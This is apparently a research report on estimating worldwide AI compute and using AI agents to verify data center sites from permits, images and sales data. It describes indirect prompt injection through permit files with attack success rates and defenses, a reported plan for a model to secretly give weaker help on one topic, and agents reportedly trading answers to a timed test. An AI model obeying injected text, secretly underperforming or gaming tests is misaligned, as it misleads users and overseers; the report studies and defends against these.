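Epoch AI could test its full model when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its combined count was about 2 percent too low, but its total compute was about 7 percent too low because each Blackwell chip provides about 2.5 H100e. The Blackwell comparison is the fairer test because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly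 to fit Huang's statement.

Estimates for other companies' chips are weaker. Google designs the TPU and buys it through the chip company Broadcom, and Epoch AI infers the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than it had assumed. This raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36 percent, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent. Two months later, after a disclosure from Amazon, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. An agent that compared totals from before and after such a revision would mistake the revision for real growth or decline.

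Most of the 90 percent intervals in the sales data span a factor of about two. Growth rates can be more accurate, because an error that stays the same cancels out. If a researcher overestimates every price by a fifth, every quarter's chip count will be too low by the same proportion, and the trend won't change. Errors that vary over time, such as misjudging when a new chip replaced an old one, distort the trend.

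The total also omits gaming chips and chips from smaller manufacturers, and it still includes chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference, since most of the compute ever sold was sold in the past two years.

#### Checking the trend against spending

Companies' accounts offer a rough check on the trend. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data center business brought in $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The quarterly average from February to October 2025 was $43.8 billion, so revenue doubled in about a year. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, so it is plausible that compute is growing about 2.5 times a year.

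Nvidia's $89 billion in revenue from a single quarter also suggests how much capacity a list of sites can miss. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, $89 billion would equip about 3.4 GW, more than a fifth of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites on the list.

### Tracing the chips to their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million have a known owner, is really in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100e at roughly 25 percent of the world total, which makes that total about 20 million H100e. The 15.7 million also matches the sum of the known owners' holdings. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71 percent at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million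 H100e. CoreWeave had another 0.85 million and xAI about 0.55 million, which brings the sum to 15.7 million.

H100e measures computing power, so the number of chips in the untraced part depends on their type. A million H100e could be a million H100 chips or about 400,000 B200s, which would take up far less space.

"Traced" also overstates what this method does, because nobody has followed individual chips to a building. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. For example, it attributes about 21 percent of the revenue to Microsoft and converts this into chips. The method assumes that chips sold to the largest customers stayed with them. If someone had diverted 50,000 of Microsoft's chips, the method would still count them as Microsoft's.

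To check these shares, Epoch AI compares each company's estimated Nvidia purchases with its capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was expanding its AI data centers. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent. The check is less useful for Google, which also spends heavily on its own chips, and for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses.

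Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the roughly 4.5 million H100e without a named owner to Chinese customers as a group and the other 3.36 million to everyone else. Most of the 3.36 million is probably not hidden. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e.

In April 2026, Epoch AI added an estimate that smugglers had taken between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The chips mostly seem to have passed through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia. Without this estimate, those companies' purchases would appear under other owners. An ownership table can therefore correctly show that a chip was sold but list it in the wrong country.

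### Estimating unseen sites from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many sites are missing without using chip sales. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. Two lists of data centers can play the part of the two catches:

Estimated number of sites = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both

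Suppose one agent finds 50 sites in air permits and another finds 50 in satellite images, with 25 sites on both lists. The permit search found half of the sites that the image search found, so it probably found about half of all sites. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100 sites. Together the agents found 75, which leaves about 25 that neither found.

This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a site more likely to appear on the other. Suppose 50 of the 100 sites have been in the news and 50 have not. Both agents read the news, so each finds 40 of the publicized sites but only 10 of the others. They have 32 publicized sites and 2 others in common. Each list still has 50 sites, but the overlap is now 34, so the formula gives 74 sites when there are 100. The agents have found 66 between them, so they would conclude that 8 are missing when 34 are.

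Estimating the two groups separately fixes this example. The estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50 for the publicized sites and 10 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50 for the others. In practice, a researcher may not know what made some sites easier to find, and an overlap of two sites is too small for a reliable estimate.

Published lists of AI data centers are poorly suited to the method. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and its own earlier list of chip clusters. Another researcher would probably begin with many of the same sources, and UnGovr's tracker starts from Epoch AI's data. A large overlap between such lists would therefore mostly reflect their shared sources.

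If the lists tend to cover different sites, the estimate will instead be too high. A list of American permits and a list from Chinese satellite images may share no sites at all, in which case the formula divides by zero. Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the agents in the first example failed to recognize 5 of the 25 shared sites because the permits named an unfamiliar LLC, the estimate would rise from 100 to 125. Both lists must also use the same definition of a site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart that have the same chip owner or operator, while another list might count each building separately.

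No formula can correct for sites that are hidden from both searches. If 20 more data centers had no permits and looked like warehouses from above, they would appear on neither list, and the estimate would still be 100. Collecting more permits and images of the same kind would only make the researchers more confident in that number.

AI agents could make a better test practical. One agent could search a single state's air permits while another, without seeing the first agent's results, examined satellite images of the whole state. Researchers could then compare the two lists separately for large and small sites. This would still only give them a number of sites rather than an amount of compute, and the missing sites are likely to be smaller than average.

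### Growth claims the data support

Several growth rates are in circulation, and two of them happen to have the same doubling time:

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold each quarter | Since 2022, as estimated in January 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute sold each quarter | Since 2024, as estimated in October 2026 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total compute capacity | One year, as estimated in November 2026 | 2.6× | About 9 months |
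| Largest site, by compute | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest site, by IT power | Since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |

The evidence for growth is strongest for the size of the largest site, because a missing site would affect this trend only if it were larger than the known record, and very large sites are hard to overlook. The record was about 100,000 H100e in September 2024. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, up from the 1,112,000 it had listed a few days earlier and close to the 1.4 million it had forecast a year before. At that size, the record has doubled every seven months since September 2024. The pace may not continue, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

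CoreWeave's total is one of the easiest for outsiders to check, because the company is publicly traded, does little besides renting out AI chips and reports its power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Two checks give similar results. The estimated chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Applying Abilene's ratio of compute to power to CoreWeave's power capacity gives 734,000 H100e, which is close to the estimate but below the interval, so the interval is probably too narrow.

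Companies that rent their compute are much harder to check. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its capacity had grown from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chip ownership can't confirm that growth, because the chips belong to Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies that also have other customers. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, but spending is only a partial guide to compute growth because the amount of compute a dollar buys also changes.

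The data are better for ranking countries by AI computing power than for estimating each country's growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers on its list and China had 15 percent. Chip sales suggest that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The two Chinese shares can both be right, because the first is based on where the listed machines are and the second on who bought the chips. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips would raise the second share to between 7 and 13 percent. The United States is well ahead on all of these measures. But the uncertainty about smuggling is larger than China's recorded total, so a growth rate for China based on official sales could be badly wrong.

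Chip sales suggest that the world's total AI computing power is growing about 2.5 times a year. Published estimates have fallen from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year, but they cover different periods, so the fall doesn't show that growth slowed during 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes the older estimate as a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, so it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. The newer estimate starts in 2024.

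Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

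## How reliable the agents are, and how to check and protect them

When an AI agent misreads a permit, the error can carry into the estimates of the site's power and compute, and then into the world total. AI companies and researchers publish test scores for several of the skills an agent needs, but most of the tests are tidier than work with real county permit records.

### Tests of the separate skills

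Agents now do very well on tests of web search. BrowseComp, one of the most widely used, consists of questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in September 2026, reports scores of 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But every BrowseComp question has an answer, so an agent that has found nothing should keep looking. An agent searching county records for a site's permit also has to decide when to stop, because the permit may not exist.

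Some newer tests are closer to permit work. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) describes WideSearch, in which an agent fills in a table from web sources, much as it would compile a list of sites. *DeepWeb-Bench* itself belongs to a harder group of tests, in which agents have to combine the numbers they find using arithmetic and modeling assumptions, as a researcher does when estimating H100e from cooling towers.

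Many permit portals also require the agent to fill in search forms and click through the results. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in ordinary computer software, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task. If each portal took that long, one agent would need about 2,100 hours to search the roughly 3,100 American counties. Running many agents at once would make the search fast enough, but the score suggests that they would fail to search many of the portals.

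**Long documents.** In the MRCR test, a model must reproduce one of eight near-identical passages hidden in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (word fragments), the longest of which would fill roughly a thousand pages. On texts up to twice that length, it scored 96.3 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model. Few permit files are that long, so finding a figure in clean text is nearly a solved problem.

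Interpreting the figure is harder. Permit files contain scanned pages, superseded versions, and tables that give the units only once. As with the Omaha permit, an agent could copy every figure correctly and still mistake fuel input for electrical output.

**Citations.** In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports answering research questions drawn from a set of 130. They then retrieved each cited page and had another model judge whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 percent of the links worked, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

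More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Permit work needs long searches, so it may be better to have an agent write up one county or site at a time than a whole state.

The scoring was strict in that a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it, so a correct citation could fail because of a sentence it was never meant to support. Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity,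 on which the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality.

All these models are older than the ones now on sale, which probably do better. On OpenAI's internal test of hallucination (making false or made-up statements), GPT-6 Astra's rate was 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent for its predecessor. But even a low error rate leaves many errors in a large database. If each of 99 sites has ten cited figures and 94 percent of the citations are correct, about 60 citations are wrong.

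**Satellite images.** None of the tests on OpenAI's page uses satellite images. The closest is ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model locates small buttons and icons in detailed screenshots. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent on it. A model that can do this may also be able to count the fans on a chiller, but screenshots are sharp, while a fan in a satellite image may be a few blurred pixels in shadow. With his classifier, Joshua Clymer tested only whether a model can find data centers, which is easier than identifying the equipment on their roofs. Even Epoch AI's researchers have misidentified cooling equipment, so a verifier should check what an agent reports about a roof before relying on it.

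None of these tests covers the whole job, from finding the right permit to producing an estimate in H100e. Small error rates add up over many steps. If the job has five steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and errors are independent, the agent will get everything right only 77 percent of the time. The most relevant evidence is probably Epoch AI's trial on its own research tasks, in which no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

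### Typical errors and how to spot them

An agent can give the right answer after a flawed search. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify the errors in complete logs of agents' searches. In one set of 100 tasks, an agent running on GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times. It gave the right answer in 41 tasks, but only 19 searches were free of errors, so at least 22 of the right answers came from flawed searches.

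Other agents failed differently. One based on the model MiroThinker-30B seldom stopped early on BrowseComp, but it kept issuing poor queries in 47 of 100 tasks. Among agents that write long reports, one made claims that went beyond its evidence in 80 of 100 tasks, and another drifted from its instructions in 51.

These agents ran on small or older models, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The types of error change more slowly. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the company's current model, still includes advice for when the model ends its turn before finishing the work.

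A reviewer can catch many of these errors with a provenance record, a log that links each figure to its source document or image and records the steps the agent took with it. The record should include the exact passage, the document's date and whether the capacity is planned, permitted or operating. It should also list the searches that found nothing. The table lists some common errors and their signs.

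| Error | Example | Signs in the provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two projects | The agent assigns an Amazon permit to Meta's site in the same business park | The only link between the documents is a shared mailing address or business park, with no matching parcel or full legal name |
| Taking planned capacity for operating capacity | The agent counts every building in a permit as running | The only source is an application or announcement from before the opening date |
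| Counting a copy as a second source | The agent cites Epoch AI and a tracker that uses Epoch AI's data | Both pages give the same unusual figure, and one links to the other |
| Reporting "nothing found" after a shallow search | The agent searches a portal only for "Google" | The log has one or two queries and none for the LLC, the address or the parcel number |
| Citing a page without reading it | The agent takes a figure from a search engine's preview | The log has no step in which the agent opened the page |

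The software that runs the agent should write this log automatically, because an agent's own account of its work may not mention the searches it skipped. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but an automatic list of the pages the agent opened doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Reviewers also need to see which searches failed for technical reasons. When Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B on BrowseComp tasks, websites blocked the agent in 392 of 4,666 steps, or about 8 percent. If a county portal blocks the agent, the agent should record "could not search" rather than "no permit found".

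Xie and colleagues followed a similar rule, leaving a site unresolved if there was no clear public evidence that it was used for AI. They also used commercial directories only to find and cross-check sites, and took the details of each facility from public sources that readers can trace. This reduces the risk of counting a copied figure twice.

Some errors leave no obvious sign in the log. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 tends to cite literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and misjudges which technical details matter. That test was about biology, but an agent could make the same mistake here by citing a genuine permit for the right company but the wrong phase of the project. Someone who knows the site would have to read the permit to catch the error.

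### What happened in two agent-assisted investigations

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to build a database of AI data centers belonging to six large companies. The model drew on company reports, policy documents and news articles to predict where each company would expand, then filled in technical details for each site, including how many chips were training models and how many were serving users. Companies almost never publish such numbers for individual sites, so many of the entries must be guesses.

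The researchers checked the total but reported no accuracy figures for individual sites. They project that the six companies will use between 239 and 295 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, and a separate calculation based on an International Energy Agency forecast gives 265. This agreement is weak support for the database because the researchers chose the growth rates themselves, and the total could be right even if half the sites were in the wrong place.

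The location scoring is also a problem. A region's score depends partly on how positively the documents describe it, on a scale from −1 to +1, so the formula, taken literally, can give a region a negative probability. A company could also raise a region's score by writing about it more positively. One author works at Meta, which is one of the six companies.

Guidi and colleagues instead bought a commercial list of 675 large American sites, only 397 of which had power figures, and validated every site in their sample by hand. This is slow, but it checks the sites themselves. A middle course is to have several agents check and repair data from the web. *The AI Committee* (2025) tested such a system on three datasets that people had annotated. A public dataset of a few hundred permit files, also annotated by people, would do a lot to settle how accurate agents are at this work.

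The second investigation looked for traces of AI agents themselves. In September 2026, Reuters described a report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Within hours, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had an AI agent use the report's data to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, a volunteer group that includes him has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki.

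The agent was clearly useful for finding leads. A later update to the original report added ten websites that nobody had previously disclosed. But many of the volunteers' finds consist of only a few posts, and much of the material has no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but mostly couldn't tell which company was running the agents, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki.

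Publishing the telltale phrases also made them less reliable as evidence, because anyone could copy them into a hoax. Posts with a trustworthy date from before the report are therefore much better evidence than later ones. Similarly, if verifiers publish the exact clues their agents look for when checking data centers, other people can fake those clues.

### False records and altered images

Developers and their contractors write most of the records that an agent reads. Understating a project in a permit application is risky for a company, because it could not legally run the generators it left out and regulators can punish false statements.

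A developer can easily add misleading records by registering dozens of LLCs, asking several utilities for the same power and applying for land it may never use. Developers already do much of this for ordinary business reasons. Language models make it even easier, because they can write a plausible application in minutes. A verifier can respond by giving more weight to evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a completed land purchase, a signed tax agreement or equipment on the ground.

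Agents can also be too trusting. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is its readiness to accept claims of authorization it can't verify. A similar agent might believe a web page labeled as an official correction to a permit. The agent should treat the correction as a new claim until it finds the same text on the regulator's site.

Anyone with an image editor can remove a row of chillers from a satellite picture. The risk is greatest for images that an agent finds on social media or a project's website. Buying the image directly from the supplier avoids most of this risk, and the verifier can check it against a second supplier's picture from the same week. Free Sentinel-2 images can confirm that a building exists, but they are too coarse to show chillers. The verifier should also keep the original file so that others can examine it. These steps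 don't help if the developer has hidden the equipment itself.

### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can also target the agent through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in a document or web page to make an AI agent that reads it follow the attacker's instructions. Permit files are an obvious place for such text, since they include documents from the developer, its contractors and sometimes members of the public who comment on a project. An agent that obeyed it might leave out a building or report a lower figure, and a reviewer could easily take the result for an ordinary mistake.

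How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

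If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, attackers would have reached 90 percent after 12 tries. The much slower rise suggests that the model resisted some attacks every time and was consistently vulnerable to others. Running the same model again is a poor defense against injection because the same injected text may work both times.

Newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection. In May 2026, attack success rates on the LivePI benchmark ranged from 10.7 percent against Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared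 with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

Progress against prompt injection has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and criticized Anthropic for giving this result little prominence under a reassuring headline. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

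A score of zero in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and real attackers can look for cases the testers missed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

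The most useful defense is to limit what a deceived agent can do. For example, one agent can read the documents but cannot send messages, change the database or open other sites. It returns only a few fixed items, such as the number of generators and the date, and a second agent that never sees the original text does the remaining work. This stops an instruction planted in a document from reaching the second agent, but the first agent can still pass on a false number.

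Verifiers can catch some of those false numbers by having a model from another company read the same file. They can also compare the text that the software extracts with what a person would see on the page, which reveals hidden text. Either check can fail, because the same attack may work on both models and an attacker can write the instructions in plain sight. A person should therefore read the original documents before anyone acts on a finding.

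### A procedure for checking the results

Before trusting an agent, the verifier should test it on cases with known answers. Some should be real sites whose permits appeared after the model's training ended, so that it can't answer from memory. Others should be invented companies, for which the right answer is that nothing exists. The invented records should go in a private copy of a permit database, because they would mislead other users of the public one. A few test documents can also contain a harmless injected instruction, to see whether the agent follows it.

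A small test set gives only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent finds 17 of 20 real sites, its true rate could be between about 62 and 97 percent.

**Independent repeat runs.** Two or three agents should then do each search without seeing one another's results. If each agent misses 20 percent of sites and the misses are independent, three agents together will miss 0.8 percent. But if half of each agent's misses are sites whose permits exist only on paper, which no agent can find, three agents will still miss about 10 percent. The runs should therefore use models from different companies and start from different kinds of records.

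Repeating a search is cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. If the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 in a search, the search costs $18. Three searches for each of 99 sites would then cost about $5,300, roughly the price of a few high-resolution satellite images.

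The agent also needs a rule for when to leave a case unresolved. If naming the wrong owner does nine times as much harm as naming the right one does good, the agent should name an owner only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate, so the verifier should set the rule using the seeded cases. If matches on a full legal name were right 98 percent of the time in the test, and matches on a mailing address only 60 percent, the agent can report the first kind and mark the second as unresolved. The verifier should also publish the share of unresolved cases, since an agent can avoid errors by answering almost nothing.

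**Human review of a random sample.** People should check every figure for the largest sites, which matter most to the total, and a random sample of the rest, including cases in which the agent found nothing. If reviewers check 60 random entries and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 5 percent. To show that it is below 1 percent, they would need about 300 entries without an error. Reviewers who choose the entries themselves tend to pick ones that seem odd, so they can miss wrong answers that the agent stated confidently.

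#### False alarms in a search of 100,000 buildings

Even with a low error rate, a search for something rare can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an image model examines 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are data centers. It finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings, or 999. The verifier then checks each flagged building against permits and utility records. This step keeps 90 percent of the real data centers (about 86) and 1 percent of the false alarms (about 10).

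| Stage | Data centers | Other buildings | Data centers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged in images | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Still flagged after the records check | 86 | 10 | 90% |

After the first stage, more than nine in ten flagged buildings are false alarms, even though the model correctly classifies 99 percent of ordinary buildings. At half an hour per building, one person would need about 14 working weeks to review all 1,094 flagged buildings. The model would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of ordinary buildings for half of the flagged buildings to be data centers.

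The records check solves most of the problem only because its errors are independent of the image model's. A cold-storage warehouse might have rooftop cooling, backup generators and a large power connection, so it could pass both checks. If 100 of the 999 false alarms were buildings like that, about 109 false alarms would remain after both checks, and fewer than half of the buildings still flagged would be data centers. The records check also wrongly rejects nine real data centers.

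### When the audited company makes the model

The strongest agents run on models from companies whose data centers are under scrutiny, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such a company could train its model to be lenient when investigating it, or see from the queries what an investigator is looking for. It could also withdraw the investigator's access.

The evidence suggests that deliberate or accidental favoritism is small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests for it. According to the online summary *Section 4a*, self-serving bias was at a new low in 2,300 test sessions, and where it did appear, the model was reluctant to disparage Anthropic. *Section 4b* describes a test of whether models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. These results are only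 partly reassuring, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and neither summary mentions a test of estimating the company's computing power.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases the model would secretly give less effective help with developing frontier AI models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, and that users would now always see when a weaker model had taken over. Anthropic aimed the limits at people building AI models rather than people investigating AI companies, but a company that can secretly weaken answers on one topic could do so on another.

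The limits would have affected only 0.03 percent of queries, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that many more users would have wondered whether an odd answer was sabotage. Audits have the same problem, because a developer that disputes a finding could claim that a rival's model was biased against it. The verifier would need evidence to answer that claim.

Visible model switches also make results harder to reproduce. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards pass queries on some topics to another model, in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and sometimes catch harmless requests. The provenance record should therefore name the model that gave each answer.

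The simplest remedy is never to let a company's model make the final judgment about that company. A Google model could check findings about Anthropic, and an Anthropic model findings about Google. This works less well if the companies share an interest, such as making all such estimates look unreliable.

Verifiers can also download a model with open weights and run it on their own computers, where its maker can neither change it nor see the queries, but they would give up some quality. The three open models that Onweller and colleagues tested produced usable cited reports only 17 to 40 percent of the time, though newer ones are probably better. On LivePI, attacks succeeded 16.6 percent of the time against the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, more often than against Opus 4.6 but less often than against GPT-5.3-Codex. Verifiers who stay with a company's service can ask it not to store their queries,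 an option OpenAI offers to eligible customers, but they have to trust the company to comply.

A verifier can test whether an agent favors the company that made its model by swapping names. The verifier would copy 200 permit files, change the company name in each copy, and have the agent estimate the computing power in both versions. If the agent consistently gives lower estimates or abstains more often when the model's maker is named, the model is biased. The test fails if the model recognizes a real site from its address, so the files should describe new or invented sites.

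## What developers and states could still hide

An AI agent would miss a site that left no documents, even if it never misread one. How much a developer or state could hide depends mostly on the site's size and whether anyone is actively trying to conceal it.

### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what satellite images and utility records would show for data centers of different sizes, assuming about 1 kW of power per H100e.

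| Site | Steady power use | Cooling equipment | Others with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, common on hospitals and supermarkets | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-meter container | Millions of mid-size American businesses |

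Because of these differences, they put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100e for sites that nobody is hiding. Electricity records are of limited help because a utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load but can't tell whether it comes from AI. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW, and many factories that run day and night.

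The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin because it comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's small classifier test, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge as a limitation of their paper. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The limit is on heat and power, so the amount of compute that fits under it keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that the building Google opened in Omaha in June 2026 has about 1,400 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and that the one due in July 2028 will have about 5,100. A 10 MW site with the later chips would hold about 50,000 H100e. A verifier who promises to find every site above 10,000 H100e may not be able to keep that promise for long.

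Proposed international agreements would also regulate clusters far below this limit. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require monitoring or a license for clusters above a set size, equivalent to 16, roughly 100 and roughly 1,000 H100s. Two of the proposals would also ban larger clusters, one above roughly 10,000 H100s and the other above roughly 100,000. Satellites could help enforce the bans, but the monitoring rules would need other evidence.

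### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This is partly because states control much of the evidence. Anyone can buy a satellite image, but a survey plane needs permission to enter a country's airspace, and meter readings require a utility's cooperation. An operator can also generate its own electricity. The roughly one million H100e with no known owner is only a loose upper limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that researchers have barely studied active concealment, so their range is based on judgment.

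Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that gigawatt sites are hard to keep secret because thousands of people from many organizations build them, and vetting everyone is difficult. The Stargate site in Abilene had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Satellites can also photograph the cooling equipment, which has to be outdoors. Epoch AI therefore thinks it is misleading to compare AI development with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb.

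The visible equipment is the stronger part of this argument. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and still kept its purpose from the public, though not from Soviet spies. However, there were no satellites at the time to photograph its sites.

Epoch AI's view is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's because the two concern sites of different sizes. A secret gigawatt campus is very unlikely, but a secret 20 MW site is quite possible. A gigawatt site uses about 100 times as much power as the smallest sites that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find, and about eight times as much as a site with 100,000 H100s. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI says it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW and that these could add up to a significant amount of compute.

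A site of a few tens of megawatts could still do enough computation to train a leading AI model. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s running continuously for two years could perform 10²⁷ operations. That is about twice the training compute that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, a leading model in 2025. Such a site would draw about 32 MW.

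### Spreading the work over many sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange their updates after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Distributed training reduces this traffic so that the chips can be far apart. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes experiments with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance.

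Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google DeepMind has since used a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The training used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often supply. In one simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the conventional method needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while the new method needed 0.84.

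Google's purpose was to cope with hardware failures and make use of spare chips, but others could use the published method to avoid detection. Both models are small, so the results don't show how well a frontier model would train this way.

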